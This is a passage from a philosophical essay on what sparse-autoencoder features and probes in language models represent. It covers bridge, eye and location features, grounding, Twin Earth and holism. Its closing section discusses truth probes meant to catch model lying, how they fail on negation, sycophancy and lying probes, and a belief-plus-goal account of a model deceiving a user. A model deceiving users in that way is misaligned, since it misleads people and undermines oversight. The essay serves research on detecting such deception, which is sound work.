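Dretske's solution was that the same information can reach a person by several routes. He noted that a belief contains no record of how its information arrived. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes his 1981 example of someone who believes that Elmer died. The person may have read it in the newspaper, heard it from someone else or seen it happen, and the belief is the same in each case.

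In "Misrepresentation", published in 1986, Dretske turned this into an argument about distal content. Garson explains it with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or sound:

1. The rat has an internal state R, and the system that produces R has the function of detecting snakes.
2. If only one signal could cause R, nothing would decide whether R represented the signal or the snake.
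3. But a certain image and a certain sound can each cause R without the other. R does not represent the image, because it is tied just as closely to the sound, and it does not represent the sound for the same reason.
4. R might still represent "this image or this sound".
5. However, the rat can learn new signals, such as a smell, so the list of signals can grow while R goes on doing the same job.
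6. Only the snake stays the same throughout, so R represents the snake.

For a feature, the signals are names, descriptions and pictures. The third step requires a relation that holds over many kinds of input. Adding more English passages that name the bridge would not help, because they all contain the same signal, whereas a photograph would add a different one.

The argument has two weak points. Its first step assumes that the function is to detect snakes rather than signals of snakes. That assumption needs support for a language model, since training rewards a feature for anything it does that improves predictions. The fifth step appeals to learning, and Loewer objects that there is always a complete list of signals in the end, so R could represent whatever is on that list. Garson replies that nothing in the rat has the function of responding to that particular list. The mechanism's function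 is to produce R in response to whatever signals the rat has learned. *Naturalizing Semantics* is less optimistic, and argues that appealing to learning and to a meaning that stays constant over time does not establish that a state can misrepresent anything.

A prompt can introduce a new signal even though a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on the name "bar" in a program that defined "bar" as adding its two inputs, but not in one that defined it as multiplying them. It was also active when "bar" only called another function that did the adding. When the researchers held the latent at five times its normal maximum on a program that multiplied 1 by 2, Sonnet output 3 and text stating that the function returned a sum.

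"Bar" has no connection with addition outside such a program, so the latent did not represent that string. The prompt had made the string a signal for addition, much as experience might make a smell a signal for snakes. One could test the bridge latent the same way by writing a story in which the characters call the bridge "Old Rusty" and checking whether the latent is active when the nickname appears again.

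### Languages, descriptions and photographs

The bridge latent was the most active latent on Wikipedia sentences in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, none of which included any English in parentheses. The Russian name uses the ordinary Russian words for "golden" and "gate", while the Greek sentence spells the English name phonetically in Greek letters. The latent's response therefore does not depend on a single spelling or alphabet.

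But all six sentences name the bridge, so they are strong evidence against the label "the string 'Golden Gate Bridge'" but weak evidence against "the bridge's name, in any language". Descriptions that leave out the name are a better test. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report that the latent also responds to "the colored bridge in SF". They argue that training encourages such responses because a model has to predict what comes next whether a writer names the bridge or calls it San Francisco's most famous landmark. They use Millikan's term "same-tracking" for the ability to recognise one thing through its different appearances. However, one short description is little evidence, and this one contains both "bridge" and an abbreviation of the city's name.

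Photographs are the most informative case, because they reach the model by a different chain:

bridge → light → camera → image data → activation

The chain through photographs and the one through text share only the bridge at one end and the model at the other. That makes the bridge a natural candidate for what the latent represents, although other things at the same end, such as suspension bridges in general, remain possible. Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder on text alone, and the experiment shows that photographs also activate a direction it found. Because Anthropic had trained Sonnet itself on images too, the experiment does not show that a model can learn from text what a bridge looks like.

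An opponent could reply that the model recognises the photograph and retrieves the bridge's name, and that the latent responds to the name. The latent comes from the middle of the model, so earlier layers could already have done this. Testing the latent on the Golden Gate Bridge Café would help, since a latent for the name should be as active on the café as on the bridge.

The answer may also vary with the layer. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin et al., 2025) compared how models that accept both text and images handle equivalent tasks in each form. The vectors for image data became similar to those for the matching text only towards the later layers, too late to have much effect on later positions. Copying the image vectors from later layers back into earlier ones closed about a third of the performance gap between images and text. A latent from an early layer of such a model might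 therefore respond to a thing's name but not to its picture, even if later layers represent the two similarly.

### Features shared between languages

The bridge latent is a single case. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined whether models often use the same features for different languages. It used circuit tracing, which links features into a chain of steps from a prompt to an answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active and activated features for largeness. The model then answered in the language of the question. Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

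Other groups have found a similar arrangement in different models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using individual neurons. It found hundreds of neurons that strongly encoded which language was in use, and tens that encoded the concept or attribute. The concept neurons were in the early and middle layers, while the language neurons occurred at all depths, with a large peak in the final layers, where the model produces its output words. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found that the models used very similar features across languages, then decoded them in ways specific to each language.

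These results are strong evidence against the view that models represent only particular words. However, "small" and its French and Chinese equivalents are all words, so a feature they share could represent "a word that means small". Comparing translations is therefore a better test of whether a feature depends on spelling than of whether it depends on language at all.

### How much of a passage a feature concerns

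A string can be a single token, while a topic usually affects a whole passage, so measuring how many tokens a feature concerns could help to show whether it represents a string or a topic. A proposal from 2026 uses mutual information for this, and counts a feature as concerning the tokens with which it is correlated. Counting the tokens that could affect the feature would not help, because in a model that processes text from left to right, nearly always all the tokens so far could affect it.

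In an invented set of three-word texts, half are about the bridge, and each of their words is "fog" or "cable" with equal probability. The other half are about baking, and each of their words is "flour" or "butter". One feature is active when the text is about the bridge, and another is active when the second word is "cable". The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between each feature and each word.

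| Feature | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is about the bridge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The second word is "cable" | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

Any one of the three words reveals the topic, so the topic feature is equally informative about all of them. The "cable" feature is most informative about the second word, but it also carries some information about the other two, because "cable" occurs only in texts about the bridge. A rule that counted every correlation would therefore assign both features to the whole text. It is more useful to compare the values within each row, which are equal for the topic feature and highest at the second word for the "cable" feature.

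Ablation would give a different answer, because it measures which predictions a feature affects. Removing the topic feature could make the model worse at predicting the second and third words, but it could not affect the first, which the model has to predict before it has read anything. The topic would then seem to concern only two of the three words.

The measure suits real text less well, since it compares the same position across many passages. The third token of a random passage from the web has no fixed role, so even a feature for the passage's topic may have only a faint correlation with it. Nor can mutual information favour the bridge over the text. If the bridge affects a feature only through the tokens, then

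I(bridge; F) ≤ I(tokens; F)

and the tokens taken together always do at least as well. A level row is evidence against a single word, but it is compatible with a topic, the bridge, or a large set of strings.

### A large class of equivalent strings

An opponent of distal content can accept all the evidence so far. On this view, the latent represents a very large class of strings and image data, rather than the bridge itself. The class includes names, translations and descriptions. This is the fourth step of Dretske's argument applied to a model.

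A useful reply is to test the feature on forms that nobody would have put on the list beforehand. Researchers at Anthropic did this in October 2025 with a latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was active on descriptions of eyes in several languages. They gave the model faces made of keyboard characters and faces written in SVG, a code that describes shapes by their positions and sizes. They removed all comments and descriptions, so no words identified the face or its parts. The latent was active on an "@" used as an eye in one face and on the code for a small circle used as an eye in another.

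The latent's activity also depended on context. An "@" on its own did not activate it, but one that followed the top of a head did. When the researchers moved the eyes in front of the rest of the face, the activity disappeared, presumably because nothing earlier in the text suggested a face. Features from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded to the body parts of a dog in a hand-drawn SVG, whose code is unlikely to have been in the training data.

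The opponent can add these strings to the class too. A complete class always exists, because the model's weights determine which strings activate the latent, including strings nobody has written. But such a class exists for every feature, whatever it represents. It also doesn't help predict which new strings will activate the latent, whereas someone who thinks the latent represents eyes can predict that it will respond to the small circles in a drawing of a cat. The opponent can make the same prediction by describing the class as "strings that depict or describe eyes", but only because that description mentions eyes.

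The view that a feature represents the class of everything that activates it also has trouble explaining mistakes. In another SVG drawing of a dog that a language model had generated, the feature for eyes was active on the ears and nose. When the researchers moved the mouth's code away from the eyes, the feature for mouths was most active on a red collar. If the features represent eyes and mouths, these responses are errors, like seeing a face in a cloud, but on this view they are all correct.

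Garson discusses the philosopher Peter Schulte's general rule that a perceptual state represents its most natural cause, meaning the one least like a list. The rule would exclude the class of strings. Garson finds this result plausible but the rule ad hoc, and prefers Dretske's appeal to learning. For features, the rule seems easier to defend as ordinary scientific practice, since researchers in any other field would reject a list of cases if a short description predicted new ones. It still has to allow for features that do respond to a list, as some polysemantic neurons seem to.

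None of this shows that the eye latent is connected to eyes in the way a person's concept of eyes is. Beckmann and Queloz describe a sceptic who points out that any model that compresses text efficiently will develop internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. On this view, even a feature that correlates very specifically with the bridge need not be about the bridge. If the feature does represent something, the argument from several routes makes the bridge a better candidate than any one string, but it doesn't settle whether text alone can connect a model to the world.

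### What a response to one spelling would show

If a feature responds to only one spelling, the argument from several routes does not apply, and the feature more likely represents the string than the thing it names. For example, Ronge and colleagues found a latent for "coff" that was active on "coffin" but not on an ordinary passage about coffee. Other features fall in between, responding to several forms but not all. The table gives some possible results for a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge".

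| English name | Name in other languages | Description without the name | Photograph | Café named after the bridge | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | silent | silent | silent | active | the string |
| active | active | silent | silent | active | the bridge's name |
| active | active | active | active | silent | the bridge, or passages and pictures about it |

A feature with the last pattern might still represent a kind of landmark. Testing it on Alcatraz and the Brooklyn Bridge would address that possibility, because the dispute is about how to classify the thing, not where it lies on the chain.

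A narrow response can also come from the autoencoder. A large SAE might split one feature for the bridge into separate latents for its English name, its Japanese name and pictures of it, just as larger SAEs split the latent for base64. Each latent would appear to detect only one form, even if the model used a single direction for all three. Before concluding that a model represents only the bridge's name, researchers would have to check whether these latents have similar directions and whether a smaller SAE has one latent that responds to all three forms.

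## Whether a model trained on text can represent the world

The argument from several routes supports the view that the Golden Gate Bridge latent represents the bridge itself rather than any one string, but it assumes that a language model can represent bridges at all. The training data of a text-only model includes the word "bridge" and the words people tend to write near it, but no bridges, so the model's features may represent only patterns among words.

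In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Its replies about coconuts may be convincing, but it has never seen a coconut and can't connect the signal with the fruit. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) replies that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in its version the islanders may never notice the switch. Good answers alone don't remove the worry, because it concerns what the octopus's signals are about.

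*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* suggests that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. It leaves open whether the octopus would then represent the catapult.

### The vector grounding problem

The octopus story updates an older problem. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so a reader who knows no Chinese never learns what any of them stand for. Harnad thought that the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by rules, were in the same position, and that any meaning in their output came from the people who read it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face the same problem with vectors in place of symbols, and call it the vector grounding problem. They ask only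 whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world without a human interpreter. A model with such states would not necessarily understand anything or be conscious.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different relations.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects, in the case of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Referential | the representation of the word, and dogs |
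| Sensorimotor | the representation of the word, and images of dogs or the feel of stroking one |
| Relational | the representation of the word, and those of "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | one speaker's understanding of the word, and another's |
| Epistemic | the representation of the word, and stored facts about dogs |

Of the five kinds of grounding, only referential grounding connects a representation to things in the world, such as dogs. The other four connect one representation to another, which leaves open how any of them comes to be about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore deny that adding images to the training data solves the problem by itself. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of such recordings from millions of people. The network's representation of football would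 have rich links to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but the network, like a language model, would have learned only from records of people's contact with the world.

### Two conditions for being about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions for representation from the main philosophical theories of content. An internal state must carry information about a thing through a causal chain, which may be long. Learning or selection must also have given the state the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes misrepresentation possible, as in other function-based theories.

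They think text can satisfy the first condition because people write it in response to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. A language model would be another link in such a chain of testimony.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a significant hurdle in the fact that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that a coconut is near the writer. One possible reply is that the information concerns coconuts in general. If coconuts grew underground, people would have written different things about them, and training would have produced a different network. The network's weights do then depend on what that kind of fruit is like, but Dretske's definition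 of information concerned a signal about one particular thing on one occasion.

The second condition is harder to meet. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. Most chatbots then go through further training, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the model to score well with that network. Raters are usually told to favor truthful answers, so the model's success now depends partly on facts about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that RLHF can give a model functions that involve the world.

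Williams gives an example of the difference. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while few people hear about it. A model that has only been pre-trained still succeeds when it completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", because people still write that, but a model trained to give true answers fails if it gives the same completion.

One might object that raters can reward only what they believe. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, RLHF would favour "Sydney", which suggests that the model's function is to please raters rather than to be accurate. A defender can reply that raters approved most of the rewarded answers about capitals because those answers were true and the raters knew it, so truth still helps explain what training preserved. This reply is weaker for subjects on which raters are often wrong.

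How RLHF affects existing features is also unclear. In a later post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states that help a model give true answers persist through this training because they carry relevant information. On that view, a feature for capital cities could gain new content during RLHF even if it kept responding to the same texts.

Pre-training may be enough in a few closed domains. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match, and they were sensible even for boards that no legal game can reach. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest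 that the need to predict moves gave the model the further function of tracking the game. However, later work suggests that the model also relies on a patchwork of narrow rules. And a few rules determine everything that is true of an Othello board, which is not the case for bridges or elections.

If these conditions are right, a text-only chatbot may represent the world while some models that process images do not. CLIP, for example, was trained to match images with captions, which did not obviously require anything more than a good match. Giving a language model a robot to instruct doesn't help it represent the world if it never learns from the results of the robot's actions. The later post notes that some newer robot models are better candidates because they learn from combinations of images, movements and instructions.

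### Two planets and two identical networks

If the content of a feature depends on causal chains and past training, it depends on facts outside the network. Philosophers call this view externalism. The best-known argument for it comes from Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two apart. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have been in the same internal state when they said "water", but Putnam held that the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

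The case carries over to language models. Suppose that people on both planets wrote identical texts until 1750. Centuries later, an engineer on each planet trains a network on those texts, using the same design, the same random starting weights and the same order of texts. Training depends only on these inputs, so it produces the same weights on both planets. Each network has a feature that is active on passages about lakes, rain and tea. Does the feature represent H₂O in one network and XYZ in the other?

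The first of the two conditions suggests that the contents differ, because one causal chain leads back to H₂O and the other to XYZ. The second condition makes this less certain. If each feature's only function is to help predict tokens, that function is the same on both planets and doesn't involve either liquid. The contents differ only if the features also have the function of carrying information about the local liquid, for instance because later training rewarded true answers about it.

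Fodor's basic formula, which considers what would activate a feature, gives a different result. If a traveller had poured XYZ into an English lake in 1750, people would have called it water and written about it as usual, and their texts would have activated the feature. The laws linking the two liquids to the feature therefore look the same on both planets. Theories that rely on actual history handle the case more easily, but they face the Swampman problem, since they imply that a perfect copy with no history would represent nothing.

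No experiment on the networks could detect the difference in content, since every text activates both features equally and steering them has the same effects. But the difference would affect whether what the networks write is true. If both wrote "Water contains hydrogen" and XYZ contains no hydrogen, an externalist would count the sentence as true from the Earth network and false from the Twin Earth network. The case is even harder for a network trained on texts from both planets, because its feature would have two causal histories, much as the word "jade" covered two minerals.

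### Wide content and wide scope

What differs between the two networks is wide content, which depends partly on a system's surroundings or history. Narrow content depends only on the system's internal state, so the two features must share it. One might describe it as "the clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes", but that description uses words such as "lake", whose own content may depend on the surroundings. A common alternative is to treat narrow content as a rule N that gives a wide content for each environment:

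N(Earth) = H₂O

N(Twin Earth) = XYZ

Narrow content is enough to predict what a network will write, because networks in the same internal state behave the same way. But deciding whether what it writes is true requires wide content.

Narrow and wide content are distinct from narrow and wide scope, which concern how many kinds of input a relation holds over. The two "water" features respond identically to every possible text, so their relations to the input have the same scope, even if their wide contents differ. Conversely, two features in one network might both represent H₂O, though one is active on water only in recipes and the other on water in any kind of text. Testing a feature on more kinds of text therefore reveals its scope, but not whether its content is H₂O or XYZ.

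### Externalism without human-specific conditions

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that what AI systems represent generally depends on their surroundings and history. In their main example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her every layer and connection in the network and lets her watch the calculation, but this doesn't answer her question. The same initial network could have learned to assess political affiliation if the bank had trained it on different data.

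Some programs are easier to explain by their internal steps. A short program declares 5,009 prime after trying to divide it by every smaller whole number from 2 upwards and finding no divisor, which is what makes a number prime. SmartCredit's weights contain nothing comparable. Cappelen and Dever compare searching them for content to examining a dollar bill under a microscope to find out why it is valuable, when its value comes from its relation to people and their practices.

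Cappelen and Dever also think that existing externalist theories suit only humans. For example, on a simple version of Saul Kripke's theory of names, which they adapt, someone gives a baby a name, and later speakers refer to that person because each intends to use the name as the previous speaker did. A neural network may have no intentions, but its outputs might still refer to things, because intending may be only the human way of keeping a word attached to the same thing. Cappelen and Dever propose to work out what conditions like this one do in the human case, and then look for anything that does the same job in a machine. For SmartCredit, the natural place to look is its training on millions of credit assessments made by people.

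The comparison with money works better for SmartCredit's score than for a single feature. The bank uses the score in its decisions, which helps explain what the score means, but it doesn't use the 13,483 that one neuron in the middle of the network produces. To apply externalism to such a neuron, researchers must first learn which inputs affect it and how later layers use it. That requires the kind of internal investigation that Cappelen and Dever think AI researchers rely on too much. The case of the two planets supports their more modest claim that no such investigation could be enough.

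### Meaning from relations among features

The content of a network's representations might instead lie in their relations to one another. Holism is the view that words get their meanings at least partly from their relations to other words in the language. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that language models work as if this were true, though he doesn't claim that their success proves it. Models place words with similar meanings near each other. Two models with different numbers of dimensions can still represent a word in the same way if it has the same nearest neighbours in both. On Grindrod's view, the word's meaning lies in its relations to these neighbours, not in its position in any one space.

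Sparse autoencoders seem to support the rival view that words get their meanings from a stock of basic parts, and that their distances from other words are only a consequence. A model's vector for "king", for example, might be a sum of features for being male, royal and a leader. Grindrod replies that a vector can be a sum of features without those features being units of meaning. Someone could print every English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten columns, and rebuild many of the words from the same strips. Studying the strips would teach us about ink and paper, but not about what the words mean.

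Real latents also make poor building blocks. Grindrod looks at the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself "growing grim". In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, four latents contribute noticeably at this word. They respond to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The first already contains most of the meaning it should help to explain. Other latents, such as one for air conditioning systems, are far too specific to be basic. An autoencoder with 34 million latents also has many more parts than English has words.

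Grindrod therefore treats features as further members of the network, each with its own neighbours, and not as a level below words. This requires the features to be countable. But features are directions, and there is always another direction between any two, so there could be infinitely many. He answers that most directions mean nothing. For example, the features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall lie close together in one of Anthropic's autoencoders, but we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between them. This is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about which directions have meaning, which a theory of content should provide. Autoencoders of different sizes also select different directions, so his account would need some independent way to decide which features belong to the network.

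The two "water" features have the same neighbours, so holism gives them the same content. Holism is therefore a theory of narrow content, and doesn't explain why one of them should be about H₂O. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that indefinitely many networks of representations could be coherent, and that something else has to connect one of them to the actual world. They allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in how they combine with other words.

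### Structures that match the world

Relations among features might reach the world if they matched relations among things. A map works this way, since places that are close together on the ground are close together on paper. In general, a structural correspondence is a way of pairing internal states with external things that preserves some relation between them. If m(a) is the thing paired with state a, then

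a stands in relation R to b exactly when m(a) stands in relation S to m(b)

R and S can be different relations. In a rat's hippocampus, cells that respond to neighbouring places in a maze tend to be active together, so how often two cells are active together corresponds to how close their places are. Williams describes a similar match in language models, even those that have processed only text. Words for similar colours, such as "turquoise" and "cyan", tend to produce similar activations.

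Such matches are too easy to find. The distances between points in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog doesn't represent asteroids. A structure may also match several things equally well. Othello-GPT's activations match the board, but they would match its mirror image just as well if players labelled the squares from the other side. Likewise, the structure of everything the two "water" networks have learned fits both planets.

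Williams therefore requires that the model exploit the correspondence, which involves two things. First, the relation between the internal states must affect later processing. A 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provides some evidence of this. They found that models answer questions about capital cities partly by adding a certain vector, which turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector on other prompts, it often pushed "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect.

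Second, the model's success must depend on how well its internal structure matches the external one. This is harder to establish because the statistics of language have a structure that resembles the world's. A model might have learned which city names tend to occur with which country names, and match the geography only as a side effect. Williams proposes a test that uses cases where the word statistics and the geography differ. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could shift a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. Better performance means more probable text for a model that has only had pre-training, and more accurate answers for one trained with RLHF.

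Chen, Gan and colleagues ran part of this comparison in 2023. They moved a model's activations for city names away from the values that a probe associated with the cities' true coordinates, and the model became much worse at naming the country each city was in. Moving the activations closer to those values helped only slightly. They did not test the other half of the comparison, moving the activations towards or away from word statistics.

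### Places and dates in static word vectors

The best-known evidence that language models contain a map of the world comes from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark. They trained linear probes on the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. The probes did well on names they had not been trained on, and Gurnee and Tegmark described their findings as basic ingredients of a world model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also cites the result as evidence of more than statistical associations.

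Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, the older kind that gives each word a single vector whatever the context. They record which words tend to occur together, and represent a name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processes the name at all. Barenholtz used the same 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, the same division into training and test items, and the same kind of probe. He measured success by

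R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

The static vectors scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 on year of death. Llama 2 7B scored much higher, at 0.87 and 0.78. Part of its advantage could come from identifying which person or place a name refers to, since an averaged vector doesn't distinguish Paris in Texas from Paris in France. Barenholtz therefore also tested static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, each tied to one particular place or person. The table compares results for the names that have such a vector.

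| | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error, km | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Typical error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Static article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 |

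The article vectors predict year of death about as well as Llama does. They match Pythia's R² on places, but Pythia's typical error is half as large. R² squares the errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong side of the world can hide a model's greater precision elsewhere. The article vectors also have an unfair advantage, because each name is already identified and the vectors were learned from Wikipedia, the source of the test items.

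Knowing only which country each place is in is also enough for a high R². Guessing the average position of that country's places every time would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A map should also show which of two towns in a country is further north, but within countries even Llama's predictions have a correlation of only 0.36 with the truth. Word associations are well suited to predicting rough location. For example, names of places further east tend to have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities.

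In a harder test, Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training and then tested it on places there. If a model had one direction for latitude and another for longitude across the whole world, a probe trained on other continents should still work. With every set of vectors, including Llama's, the probe did worse than guessing the average position of the places in the test. A linear probe could also fail if the map were curved, so this doesn't prove that Llama has no map, but it is evidence against the simplest kind.

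These results weaken the inference from decoding to a world model. How far a successful probe should raise our confidence in a map depends on the ratio

P(the probe succeeds | the model has a map) / P(the probe succeeds | it has only word associations)

If static vectors achieve much of the same success, this ratio is much closer to 1 than it seemed. Only the part of Llama's performance that word associations can't explain is evidence for a map, and its size is hard to estimate. Averaging ignores word order and context, so tests with static vectors probably underestimate how much associations can explain. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models, and the largest model he tested has only seven billion parameters. He makes a similar comparison for features of pain and emotion.

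The same numbers support the first of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions. Even an average of word vectors carries a good deal of information about where places are, so text does reflect the world. But decoding can't establish that the model uses this information as a map. The experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues goes further, since it changed the model's answers, but naming a city's country only requires sorting places coarsely, and word associations can be enough for that.

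A better test would change the location while keeping the words almost the same. A story could place an invented town a day's drive north of Nairobi in one version and a day's drive south in another. The average of the word vectors would barely change, but a model with an internal map should represent the two towns at different locations. Researchers could then shift the town's activations from the northern position to the southern one and check whether the model's answer about which border is closer changes.

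## Features labelled truth, deception and pain

People hope to use features labelled "truth", "deception" or "pain" to catch a model lying or to judge whether it can suffer, so a wrong label could do harm. Checking each label means asking which property the feature tracks, over what range of inputs, and how altering the feature changes the output.

### Probes for true statements

In 2023 several groups reported that a probe could tell true statements from false ones by reading a model's activations. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained theirs on statements they had marked as true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues did without such marks. They wrote each statement in two versions, one affirming it (x⁺) and one denying it (x⁻), and trained a probe p to make this loss small on average:

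(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second is zero when one of the probabilities is 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Truth meets both conditions, but so does any other property that a statement has exactly when its denial lacks it. Being believed by most people comes close to being such a property, and a probe that tracked it would give the wrong answer on every popular misconception.

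Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that early probes trained on affirmative sentences, such as "Paris is in France", failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France".

A later experiment suggests that such probes may not always detect truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts at each layer and measured their AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is chance). From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

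A probe that had learned nothing relevant to negated sentences would score about 0.5 on them. A score of 0 suggests that the probe tracks something negation leaves unchanged, such as whether Paris and France go together. An affirmative sentence is true exactly when the things it mentions go together, so no number of affirmative sentences could separate the labels "true" and "mentions things that go together". Negated sentences can separate them, because a negated sentence is true only when the things don't go together. In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative sentences did work on negated ones, so "true" is a better label there.

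*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggested that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe. The failures also depend on which layer researchers probe, since early and middle layers give different results.

### One truth direction or several

Besides negating statements, researchers can test truth probes on different tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred between tests of general knowledge but usually failed on new kinds of task. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes transferred only when their directions were aligned. The paper concludes that models have no universal direction for truth. But 0.5 is a high threshold for calling two directions nearly orthogonal, since it corresponds to an angle of 60°. Random directions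 in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0, so even 0.4 would suggest that two probes were related.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not transfer to those five types. Probes trained on what the paper calls "expectation-inverted" lying did worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.28. But a probe trained on all the types together did well on each of them. The paper concludes from this that general truth directions exist.

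Such a direction may exist without being a single variable that the model uses. Suppose a model has a separate direction for truth in each of several domains, d₁, d₂ and so on, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Suppose also that a statement's truth moves the activation vector only along the direction for its own domain, by t dₖ. A probe that adds all the directions together then gives

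(d₁ + d₂ + …) · t dₖ = t

in every domain, even though the model has no general feature for truth. Leaving a domain out of the probe's training and then testing on it would help to tell these cases apart.

Further training can also change how widely a truth probe applies. The same paper found that probes transferred better between sycophancy and other types of truth in base models, which have had only pre-training, than in chat models.

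There is also causal evidence that a truth direction affects a model's judgements. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted a model's activations along such a direction and got it to treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. But shifting activations along a direction for "most people would agree" might have the same effect. Popular misconceptions would be a good test of which direction they had found, because truth and popular opinion differ there.

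### Concepts, beliefs and goals

Even a perfect truth probe would not detect lying, because people and models can say false things by mistake. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes, which a single label may conflate. A proposition combines concepts, such as "kill" and "humans", into something that can be true or false. An attitude, such as a belief or a goal, is a stance towards a proposition. If both of those concepts are active, a model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

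Deception depends on attitudes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) draws on psychological research from 1983 that treats another person's false belief as a sub-goal of the deceiver's plan. On this account, a model that deceives a user about p has

belief: p is false

goal: the user believes p

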